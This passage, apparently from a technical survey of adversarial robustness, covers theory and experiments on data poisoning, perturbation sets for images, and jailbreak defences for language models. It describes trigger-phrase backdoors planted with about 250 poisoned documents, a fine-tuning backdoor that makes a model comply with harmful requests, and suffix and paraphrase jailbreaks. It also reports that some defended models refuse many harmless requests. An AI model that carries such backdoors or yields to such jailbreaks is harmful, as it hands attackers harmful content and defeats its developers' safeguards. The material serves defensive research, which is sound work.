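Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2019), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove that a small number of replacements can be enough against any deterministic learner, even if every replacement has a correct label. Choose any bad outcome, such as an error on one particular test input, and suppose that it happens for a fraction $\delta$ of random training sets of size $m$. An attacker who replaces at most

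$$\sqrt{m \ln\frac{1}{\delta\gamma}}$$

examples can then reduce the probability of avoiding that outcome to $\gamma$.

If a learner trained on 60,000 examples gets some input wrong 1% of the time, an attacker can make it wrong 99% of the time by replacing at most 743 examples, or 1.2% of the data. With 6 million examples, the attacker needs to replace at most about 7,400, or 0.12%. This upper bound grows only tenfold when the data grows a hundredfold, so it falls to a tenth as a share of the data.

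The reason is concentration of measure, which coin tosses illustrate. In 10,000 fair tosses, the number of heads exceeds about 5,116 only 1% of the time. But 99% of the time it is at least about 4,884, so turning over about 230 tails is nearly always enough to reach the rare result. Similarly, unless the bad outcome is extremely rare, replacing at most a few multiples of $\sqrt{m}$ examples is enough to make nearly any training set produce it.

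The theorem assumes that examples are drawn independently and that the attacker sees the whole training set before changing it. It shows that suitable replacements exist, but doesn't give a fast way to find them. It also doesn't rule out large certificates on easy inputs, because the attacker's limit rises as $\delta$ falls. But checking labels doesn't defend against this attack, since all of them are correct.

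### A fraction or a number

Balcan and colleagues state the attacker's budget as a fraction of the training set, while Levine and Feizi state it as a number of examples. The two are equivalent for a dataset of fixed size, but if the dataset grows, a budget of 1% allows the attacker to change more examples. A fraction suits an attacker who controls a fixed share of the contributors. A number is more natural if the attacker pays for each document planted.

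Research on poisoning the pretraining data of language models had usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed fraction of that data. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and the researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

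The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. At 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, compared with 0.0035% at 600 million. An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 600 times as much text. The number of documents needed was between 100 and 250 for every model, so it varied by a factor of at most 2.5 while the amount of clean data grew more than twentyfold. This growth is slower than the square-root growth in Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem, but doesn't contradict it, because the theorem only gives a number of replacements that is sufficient.

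Souly and colleagues found a similar result for fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These experiments don't show that 250 documents would compromise a deployed model. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. The backdoor behaviours they tested were also simple, and more complex ones may need more data. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust a threat model that gives the amount of poisoned data only as a percentage. Poisoning 0.001% of the data sounds negligible,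 but it would have been more than enough to attack the 13-billion-parameter model.

Partition voting scales differently. If the dataset and the number of partitions both grow tenfold, each base classifier has as much data as before, and the vote can tolerate roughly ten times as many insertions. So in principle, more data helps a defender who partitions it, even if it doesn't help one who trains a single model. But this is impractical for large language models, because tolerating 250 inserted documents takes at least 500 partitions. Each base model would get only about 520 million of the 260 billion tokens used to train the study's largest model. The standard amount for the study's smallest model was 12 billion.

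## When real attacks fall outside the declared set

A vote that tolerates 250 inserted documents guarantees nothing if the attacker inserts 251. Test-time guarantees also cover only the declared set, so it matters how that set differs from what the attacker can do. Let $U(x)$ be the set used in training and $T(x)$ the set of inputs the real attacker can reach. If $T(x)$ lies inside $U(x)$, the guarantee holds, and the defender has only given up some accuracy to protect against inputs the attacker can't reach. If $T(x)$ extends outside $U(x)$, the training loss doesn't bound the loss on the inputs outside $U(x)$. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call an attacker unforeseen if $T(x)$ contains all of $U(x)$ and more.

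### Norm balls that don't contain one another

An attack can fall outside the declared set just by being bounded in a different norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an $\ell_2$ distance of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255$, or 1.74, so an attack within an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 can be far outside an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5. Conversely, an attack within that $\ell_2$ ball can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit.

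The table gives the largest change that each of three common balls permits, measured in each norm. The $\ell_1$ row assumes that the attacker can move some values across the full range from 0 to 1.

| Ball | Largest $\ell_\infty$ size | Largest $\ell_2$ size | Largest $\ell_1$ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.66 | 92.2 |
| $\ell_2$, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| $\ell_1$, radius 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

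No ball contains another, because each permits changes that exceed the other two budgets. Enlarging one ball to cover the rest is a poor solution, because an $\ell_\infty$ ball would need a radius of 0.5 just to contain the $\ell_2$ ball, and that is enough to turn any image uniformly grey.

### Training on several sets at once

The defender can declare the union of several sets instead. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compare two objectives for $k$ types of attack with sets $U_1, \dots, U_k$:

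$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \max_{z \in U_i(x)} \ell(f(z), y)\Big] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k \max_{z \in U_i(x)} \ell(f(z), y)\Big].$$

The maximum is the worst-case loss over the union, so it covers an attacker who picks the most damaging type for each input. The average doesn't cover this attacker, because a model that withstands two types and always fails against a third has an average error of 1/3 even though the attacker succeeds every time. Training on either objective takes one search per type. The defender then keeps only the result with the highest loss for the maximum, or uses all the results for the average.

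The maximum would be the better objective for security if the searches were exact, but with real searches the ranking depends on the dataset. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* compares both objectives with multi steepest descent (MSD), which merges the searches. At each step, MSD tries a move suited to each norm, projects each result onto that norm's ball, and continues from the one with the highest loss. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the three budgets above. "Union" counts an image only if every attack fails.

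| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Maximum | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with training on $\ell_\infty$ alone, MSD loses about two points of clean accuracy and three points against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but its union accuracy is three times as high. That is a good trade if you don't know which norm the attacker will use. On MNIST, maximum training beat average training (42.1% versus 34.9%), and MSD reached 58.4%.

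Tramèr and Boneh measured how much robust accuracy a model loses when it is trained against several attack types, by comparing it with models trained against only one. On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and an $\ell_1$ budget of about 7.8, the single-type models reached 71.0% and 66.2% respectively. A combined model could therefore be expected to reach at most 66.2% on the union, and the best reached 61.1%. They usually found a drop of 5 to 10 points.

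Results on MNIST with three norms were much worse, at about 50%, partly because of gradient masking. Most MNIST pixels are 0, and the network learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold near the $\ell_\infty$ budget. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can't push a black pixel past that threshold, but an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker can. Because the gradient is zero below the threshold, gradient-based searches missed those attacks. The training loss therefore looked low for all three norms until Tramèr and Boneh tried attacks that don't use gradients.

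On some datasets, defending against several types of attack at once must lose some robust accuracy, even with better searches for attacks. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for inputs with one strong feature, which usually equals the label $y = \pm 1$, and $d$ weak features, each normally distributed with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ can shift the mean of every weak feature to $-y\eta$.

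A positive example after the $\ell_\infty$ attack has exactly the same distribution as a negative example after the $\ell_1$ attack. In both, the strong feature usually indicates +1 and the weak features lean towards −1. Because the labels are opposite, a classifier that does well on one must do badly on the other. The same holds with the signs swapped. Any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least 1/2, which is the error of always giving the same answer.

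For example, with 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.02$, a classifier that adds up the weak features is right 97.7% of the time. The $\ell_1$ attack hardly affects it, but an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.04 cuts its accuracy to 2.3%. Tramèr and Boneh warn that such data are much simpler than real images, so the proof shows only that a conflict is possible. They used experiments to measure how large it was in the cases they tried.

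A union also leaves out attacks that mix types, such as a slight rotation followed by slight pixel noise. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who uses a fraction $\beta$ of one budget and $1-\beta$ of the other. Mixing doesn't help the attacker against a linear classifier with two norm balls, because the drop in the margin is a weighted average of the drops the two attacks could cause alone and so can't exceed the larger one. Mixing does help when one of the attacks is a rotation. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% against the union to 62.6% against mixed attacks, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. A defender who expects rotations and noise should therefore include their combinations in the declared set.

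### Sets learned from examples

Some changes have no convenient formula. A photograph of a room changes in complicated ways when someone moves a lamp, but it is easy to photograph the room under several lamps. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* shows how to turn such pairs into a perturbation set. A generator $g$ takes an image $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, and produces an altered image. The set is everything it can produce from codes of limited size:

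$$U(x) = \{g(z, x) : \|z\|_2 \leq \varepsilon\}.$$

The attacker now searches over $z$, so the trainer can use projected gradient ascent on an ordinary $\ell_2$ ball even though the set of images has a complicated shape.

The paper sets two conditions for a good learned set. For an original $x$ and an observed altered version $\tilde{x}$, they are:

- **Necessary subset:** some image in $U(x)$ is within a small distance $\delta$ of $\tilde{x}$.
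- **Sufficient likelihood:** if the codes are drawn at random, the model gives $\tilde{x}$ at least a stated probability density.

Worst-case training needs the necessary-subset condition, since a set that misses observed changes would describe the attacker poorly. But a set containing every possible image also satisfies this condition, with $\delta = 0$. The likelihood condition discourages such sets, because a model that spreads its probability over every image assigns little to any one of them. The likelihood condition also matters to a defender who trains on random samples from the set instead of searching for the worst point.

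The generator comes from a conditional variational autoencoder, which trains an encoder to find a code for each pair and a decoder to rebuild the altered image from that code. Training this model well is enough to meet both conditions. For the necessary-subset condition, suppose the average squared rebuilding error is $e$, and a ball of codes contains 90% of the encoder's probability. At least one code in the ball must then have an error of at most $e/0.9$, because otherwise the average would exceed $e$. The ball has to be larger if the encoder's codes stray from the distribution used to define the set, but training also penalises such straying.

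The fit was good but not exact. For lighting changes, the closest image in the learned set had an average error of 0.006, against 0.049 for a randomly chosen one. For common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, such as blur, the figures were 0.005 and 0.029. A certificate over the learned set covers only images that the generator can produce, so it may not cover even a real photograph that is very close to one of them. The pairs also came from ordinary changes that were not designed to fool a classifier. If an attacker uses an effect absent from the pairs, nothing in the generator's training would have led it to produce that effect.

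### Sets based on human perception

If the attacker wants a change that people won't notice, the defender could try to cover all such changes at once. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, do this with a distance called LPIPS. It passes both images through a neural network, normalises the outputs of the internal layers, and joins them into one long vector $\phi(x)$. The perturbation set is then

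$$U(x) = \{z : \|\phi(z) - \phi(x)\|_2 \leq \varepsilon\}.$$

In a study that checked the distance against human judgement, people saw two images for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether they were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven types of attack at three strengths. When the distance was computed from the internal layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier, its average for an attack correlated strongly (0.94) with how often people noticed the attack. This correlation is between averages over groups of images, so it doesn't show that the distance is reliable for any single image.

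Laidlaw and colleagues then trained classifiers against attacks found by searching within this set and tested them on five others: $\ell_\infty$ changes, $\ell_2$ changes, distortions of JPEG compression data, slight warping and recolouring. The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes.

| Training | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
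| $\ell_\infty$ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| $\ell_2$ | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| One of the five at random | 78.6% | 38.3% | 26.4% | 61.3% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

Perceptual training gives by far the best accuracy against all five attacks together, although it trained on none of them. Its clean accuracy is 16.5 points below an undefended model's 89.1%, and a model trained against any single attack does better on that attack. On CIFAR-10, where training on the maximum over several attacks was computationally feasible, that method reached 21.4% on the union of four attacks. Perceptual training reached 21.9% or 27.8%, depending on which network computed the distance, and took a quarter of the time. The 27.8% model had a clean accuracy of only 71.6%, compared with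 84.0% for maximum training.

These results are weaker evidence about unforeseen attacks than they seem. Dai and colleagues point out that the perceptual set already contains much of what the other attacks can produce, so the attacks were new to the model but mostly within its declared set. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that the perceptually trained models fail against a strong search of the perceptual set. The ImageNet model in the table kept only 2.4% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a model trained at a perceptual radius of 1 kept 9.8% when the attacker was limited to 0.5. The training therefore produced broad resistance to five known attacks, but the worst-case loss on the declared set remained far from low.

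In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) note that neural perceptual distances, like other neural networks, are vulnerable to adversarial attack. An attacker might find an image that looks clearly different to people but is close to the original under the distance, or one that looks the same but falls outside the set. Many attackers also don't need to hide their changes. Laidlaw and colleagues say that their set excludes visible patches, such as a sticker on an object, even when the patch doesn't change what the object is.

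### Measuring a change by its direction

Muthukumar and colleagues use a photograph of a rose hip as an example. Noise can change its pixel values by as much as 240/255 and leave the fruit recognisable, while another change of the same $\ell_\infty$ size turns the picture into a different class. As with the background changes to MNIST digits, any $\ell_\infty$ budget that allows the first change also allows the second. Their alternative, projected displacement, measures how closely a change lines up with directions that lead to another class.

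The directions come from labelled training data. If $\tilde{x}$ has a different label from $x$, the unit vector from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ is an unsafe direction at $x$. In a simplified version that measures alignment by the inner product, the permitted changes are

$$\{\delta : \langle \delta, u \rangle \leq \varepsilon \text{ for every unsafe direction } u\}.$$

Suppose $x$ is at $(0, 0)$ and the only training example from another class is at $(1, 0)$. The change $(0, 0.9)$ has an alignment of 0 with the unsafe direction, while $(0.5, 0)$ has an alignment of 0.5. A limit of 0.3 permits the longer change and forbids the shorter one. A norm ball centred on $x$ that measures both coordinates equally cannot do this. The limit excludes a half-space for each unsafe direction, so the permitted set is convex and existing attacks can project onto it. Muthukumar and colleagues adapted AutoAttack in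 this way to test leading models from RobustBench.

On ImageNet, they report that the set includes large amounts of noise, blur and compression while excluding changes that alter the label. It also needs no pretrained perceptual network, so it can be used outside photography. But the quality of the set depends on the sample of other classes. If the example above had an unseen neighbour from another class at $(0, 0.5)$, the set would permit a move to it. A set of label-preserving changes also describes what the classifier ought to withstand, which may be much more than any attacker will try.

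### Bounding the loss under an unforeseen attack

Whatever set the defender picks, it would help to know how much worse things could get outside it. Dai and colleagues give a bound for a model that first turns the input into features $h(x)$ and then turns those into an answer. They define the variation of the features over the attacker's set $T$ as

$$V(h, T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z, z' \in T(x)} \|h(z) - h(z')\|_2\Big],$$

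the average distance between the two most different feature vectors that the attacker can produce from one input. Let $L_U$ and $L_T$ be the expected worst-case losses over the declared set and the larger real one. If moving the features by a distance $r$ never changes the loss by more than $Kr$, then

$$L_T(f) \;\leq\; L_U(f) + K\,V(h, T).$$

This holds because the worst point in $T(x)$ and any point in $U(x)$ both belong to $T(x)$, so their features are at most the maximum distance apart.

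The earlier linear example, with weights $(2, -1)$ and input $(1, 0.5)$, shows how loose this bound can be. The declared $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.3, and the worst-case logistic loss is 0.438. If the attacker's actual budget is 0.4, the loss rises to 0.554. The score can vary by $2 \times 0.4 \times 3 = 2.4$ over the attacker's set, and $K$ is 1 for the logistic loss, so the bound is $0.438 + 2.4 \approx 2.84$. Even if the attacker stayed within the declared set, the bound would allow the loss to rise by 1.8, because variation measures the width of the whole set instead of how far the attacker can go beyond $U(x)$.

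If we take the class scores of a neural network with cross-entropy loss as its features, $K$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$. Every wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69, so the bound guarantees an error rate below 100% only if $L_U + 1.41\,V(h,T)$ is below 0.69. One of Dai and colleagues' adversarially trained networks was wrong on 52.5% of CIFAR-10 images under attacks inside its declared set. Its $L_U$ is therefore at least 0.36, and the variation would have to be below about 0.23 to meet this condition. The bound is informative only for a model that has a low loss on its declared set and whose scores barely move on the larger one, which rules out most current image classifiers. Dai and colleagues say that the bounds can be quite loose and may predict the loss poorly.

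The defender also can't compute $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$. Dai and colleagues therefore look for a function that converts variation over the declared set into an upper bound on variation over $T$. For norm balls and linear features, such a function exists if the features don't respond far more strongly to some directions than to others. It doesn't exist in general if the defender trained only on clean data, because the declared set then contains only the original input, and variation over a single point is zero however much the features change nearby.

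For neural networks, they measured 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 for each training norm. Doubling the $\ell_\infty$ budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased variation by at most a factor of 1.72. Adding an $\ell_\infty$ ball of 8/255 to an $\ell_2$ ball of 0.5 increased it by a factor of up to 16. Other networks could exceed these factors.

The theory suggests penalising variation on the declared set during training. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the penalty raised accuracy against a union of stronger and different attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%. But clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 72.9%, and accuracy against $\ell_2$ changes of length 1 didn't improve. The penalty worked better with perceptual training at a radius of 0.5. Accuracy against the union of $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, warping and recolouring attacks rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, and clean accuracy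 fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%.

### How large to make the set

A defender with the right norm still has to choose a budget. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several $\ell_\infty$ budgets and tested each model at every budget with a 20-step gradient search. The last two rows of the table are for their own method, the Threat Conditional Network (TCN).

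| Training | Clean | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.1% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| Budget 1/255 | 93.1% | 76.8% | 20.5% |
| Budget 4/255 | 88.5% | 78.6% | 36.6% |
| Budget 8/255 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 43.1% |
| TCN, told the true budget | 93.9% | 80.5% | 45.2% |
| TCN, always set to 8/255 | 87.4% | 79.6% | 45.2% |

Increasing the budget from 1/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 9 points and raises accuracy against the strongest attack by 22.6 points. If all errors are equally harmful, the larger set is worthwhile only when attackers send more than about 29% of the inputs. If they send 2%, a successful attack has to do about 20 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, which might be true for a bank but probably not for a photo-sorting app. The calculation also assumes that the original label is still right at 8/255. With larger budgets or less distinct classes,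 some of the apparent gain may come from the model ignoring real changes in the image.

TCN tries to avoid the choice by giving one network the attack budget as an extra input. A small added network converts the budget into a scale and an offset for each group of features, so the main network can respond differently at each level. Training draws a budget $\varepsilon$ at random for each example and minimises

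$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\Big[\max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \ell(f(z, \varepsilon), y)\Big].$$

The additions increase the number of parameters by 4.6%. When Hou and Liu gave TCN the correct budget, it matched or beat the separate models on CIFAR-10 at nearly every level. It did much worse on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With a larger network and an attack of 8/255, its accuracy was 21.8%, compared with 39.6% for a model trained at that budget.

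The row where TCN knows the true budget doesn't fairly describe a deployed system, because attackers don't disclose their budget. If the operator sets TCN to "no attack" and the attacker uses 8/255, CIFAR-10 accuracy is 11.7%. An operator who doesn't know the attack strength therefore has to leave TCN at 8/255. That setting still beats ordinary training at 8/255 by about three points on clean images and two under the strongest attack, a useful improvement but much smaller than the gain from knowing the budget. Hou and Liu leave detecting the threat level to future work. A detector would give the attacker another target, since an attack that passes as a clean image would switch the network to its weakest setting.

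## Language models: perturbation sets for text

Text has no accepted equivalent of an image budget such as 8/255, which may be the wrong size but lets anyone check whether an attack stayed within it. A language model processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens, and an attacker can change any of them, add new ones, or rewrite the whole prompt in different words to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. Researchers call a prompt that succeeds a jailbreak.

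Counting changed words doesn't measure a change in meaning. "Delete the old files" and "Do not delete the old files" differ by two words but have opposite meanings, while a French translation changes every word and keeps the meaning. The perturbation set is also far too large to search completely, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a request. And a reply has no label to compare it with, so someone has to read it and judge whether it gave the attacker what they wanted.

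The perturbation set is larger still for conversations because the attacker reads each reply before writing the next message. The worst case is therefore over strategies instead of single inputs, and the judge has to evaluate the whole conversation.

### An objective for refusals

Let $H$ be a distribution over harmful requests, and let $U(x)$ contain every prompt the attacker might send to get what $x$ asks for. The model draws its reply $r$ at random from $p_\theta(\cdot \mid z)$. Let $J(x, r) = 1$ if the reply provides what $x$ asked for. For a single message, the worst-case risk is

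$$R_{\text{harm}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim H}\Big[\max_{z \in U(x)} \Pr_{r \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid z)}\big(J(x, r) = 1\big)\Big].$$

A model that refuses every request has an $R_{\text{harm}}$ of 0. The defender therefore adds a second term, $R_{\text{ord}}(\theta)$, the probability that the model fails to help with an ordinary request, and minimises $R_{\text{harm}} + \lambda R_{\text{ord}}$. The second term doesn't take a maximum over perturbations because ordinary users aren't trying to break the model.

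The weight $\lambda$ still has to be large enough that a model can't get a lower loss by refusing everything than by being useful. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests under attack and fails on 10% of ordinary ones. Its loss is $0.1 + 0.1\lambda$, while the loss from refusing everything is $\lambda$. The second is lower whenever $\lambda$ is below about 0.11.

Neither term has a useful gradient, so training needs a surrogate. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, build on a loss by Mazeika and colleagues. Each harmful request comes with a safe reply $y$ and an example of a harmful reply $\hat{y}$. The attack looks for the input $z^*$ that makes $\hat{y}$ most likely, and training then minimises

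$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid z^*)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid z^*)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ord}}\big[\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The "toward" term makes the refusal more likely, the "away" term makes the harmful reply less likely, and the "utility" term trains on ordinary requests $x'$ with good answers $y'$. The away term has no lower bound, so Xhonneux and colleagues stop rewarding reductions below a cut-off.

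A low value of this loss doesn't bound $R_{\text{harm}}$, even with a perfect search, because $\hat{y}$ is only one of many harmful replies. If a model gives each token of a 50-token reply a probability of 0.5, the whole reply has a probability of about $10^{-15}$. The model could make that exact text even less likely and still always give the same information in other words.

### Perturbing vectors instead of words

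Searching for tokens is slow. Mazeika and colleagues' method, R2D2, searches for suffixes to add to the prompt and needs about 2,570 passes through the network for each attack. Xhonneux and colleagues avoid this search by attacking the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts tokens before processing them. The attacker may replace token $i$'s embedding $E(v_i)$ with $E(v_i) + \delta_i$, where $\|\delta_i\|_2 \leq \varepsilon$. The allowed replacements form a norm ball around each embedding, so gradient search works as it does for images.

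Their search takes ten steps, or 20 passes, and the whole training run needs at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. They also propose CAPO, a version that needs no ordinary requests. CAPO compares the model's preference for the refusal under attack with the original model's preference on the unaltered prompt, which discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

Latent adversarial training moves the attack further inside the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb the hidden activations, the numbers that layers pass to one another. They perturb four layers at once, each with its own $\ell_2$ limit, and only at prompt positions. They choose perturbations that make the harmful reply more likely, and train the model to refuse anyway. To preserve ordinary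 behaviour, they either mix in training on harmless conversations or penalise differences from the original model's predictions on them.

Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with the embedding attack on Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Training took 9 times as many passes as ordinary refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. On the newer Llama 3, five kinds of attack had success rates between 1.0% and 14.3% after ordinary refusal training. The combined method reduced these rates to between 0% and 6.8%, while the score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand.

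### Does the ball contain real attacks?

The ball of embedding perturbations usually doesn't contain the attacks in the threat model. An embedding attack keeps the number of tokens fixed, but adding a suffix increases it, so no point in the ball is a suffix attack. The same goes for any paraphrase with a different number of tokens.

Swapping one token for another keeps the number of tokens the same, but most swaps fall outside the ball. Xhonneux and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length. Even two embeddings of average length with a high cosine similarity of 0.9 are 45% of that length apart. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) gives some evidence from a different application. It matched each perturbed embedding to the nearest real token and recovered the original prompt, even though the perturbations had changed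 the embeddings substantially.

A proof of robustness over the whole ball would therefore tell us almost nothing about the prompts people can type. Any protection against those prompts has to come from generalisation, which Xhonneux and colleagues report finding. Across versions of one model, Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks correlated with the loss under suffix attacks at 0.99. The reported p-value, $p = 0.0075$, matches a sample of only four models. Better evidence is that the same fine-tuning without attacks did not improve robustness.

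*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation for this transfer. It studies simplified transformers that read numerical examples and learn a linear rule from them. Its bound on the error under attack falls as the radius used in training grows. But the attacker changes numbers already in the prompt, and the embedding is a linear function of those numbers, so a large enough ball in embedding space contains the attack. This isn't true of attacks that add or replace tokens. The theorem therefore makes the transfer more plausible but doesn't prove it for real language models. The analysis also led to a penalty on the embedding matrix, which improved the balance between robustness and usefulness in tests on six language models.

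*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Fu and others found theoretical and practical evidence in 2025 that training on suffixes of one length protects against quadratically longer ones. This would shorten the discrete search, but the result applies only to suffixes.

Tests with several kinds of attack show that the transfer is incomplete. *MixAT* (2025) compares training methods on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, using 40 harmful requests. "Any attack" counts a request if at least one attack succeeds, including simply asking. The last column is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. These requests were chosen to provoke needless refusals.

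| Training | Paraphrases | Repeated rewriting | Suffixes | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embeddings | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Activations, version 1 | 62.5% | 85.0% | 45.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Activations, version 2 | 30.0% | 27.5% | 20.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
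| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

R2D2 stops every attack of the kind it trained on, yet some attack succeeds on 77.5% of requests. Training on a single norm fails against a union of norms in much the same way. MixAT does better by placing the embedding balls around paraphrases of the request as well as around the request itself. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases, its set is

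$$\{E(x') + \delta : x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \leq \varepsilon\}.$$

Training on the union of unperturbed paraphrases and a ball around the original request was less effective, with a rate of 22.5% for any attack.

The improvement can come with many more refusals of harmless requests. On the larger Qwen2.5-32B, MixAT reduced the success rate for any attack from 100% to 7.5%, but the model answered only 47.2% of the harmless requests, compared with 98.8% before. These requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so an ordinary user would be refused less often. The drop still shows that the model learned a much broader rule for refusing than the defender wanted.

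### Sets that can be stated exactly

A defender who wants a guarantee can choose a narrower set. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) considers an attacker who adds at most $l$ tokens to the end of a harmful prompt $P$:

$$U(P) = \{P + \alpha : |\alpha| \leq l\}.$$

The defence uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The filter checks the full prompt, then checks it again with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to $l$ tokens. If it labels any version harmful, the defender rejects the prompt. When an attacker appends at most $l$ tokens to a prompt $P$, one of these versions is $P$ itself, so the suffix can't hide a request that the filter would have caught without it. With $l = 20$, 21 checks cover all $10^{90}$ suffixes.

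The guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses even without a suffix, or attackers who rephrase the request. The filter also blocks a harmless prompt if any shortened version looks harmful. The method needs far more checks when the attacker can add tokens anywhere. If up to three tokens in a received prompt of 50 may be the attacker's, the filter has 20,876 versions to check.

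Randomised smoothing also works on text, with random token changes in place of pixel noise. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this noise can destroy the meaning the filter depends on. In one test, researchers repeated each harmful request up to five times in the same prompt and compared an upper limit on the certified radius based on human judgement with the limit imposed by smoothing. The gap grew from 0.02 for one copy to 6.64 for five, because the noise became more likely to remove the information that showed the request was harmful.

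Another option is to limit how improbable the text may be. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, counted pairs of adjacent tokens in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. If $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ is how often $w_n$ follows $w_{n-1}$, the perplexity of an eight-token window is

$$\Big(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\Big)^{1/7},$$

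which is high if the pairs are rare. A prompt is in the set if every window has a perplexity below 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. They avoided using a language model to measure improbability because an attacker can fool a neural network, and because slow attacks might make a model look more robust than it is.

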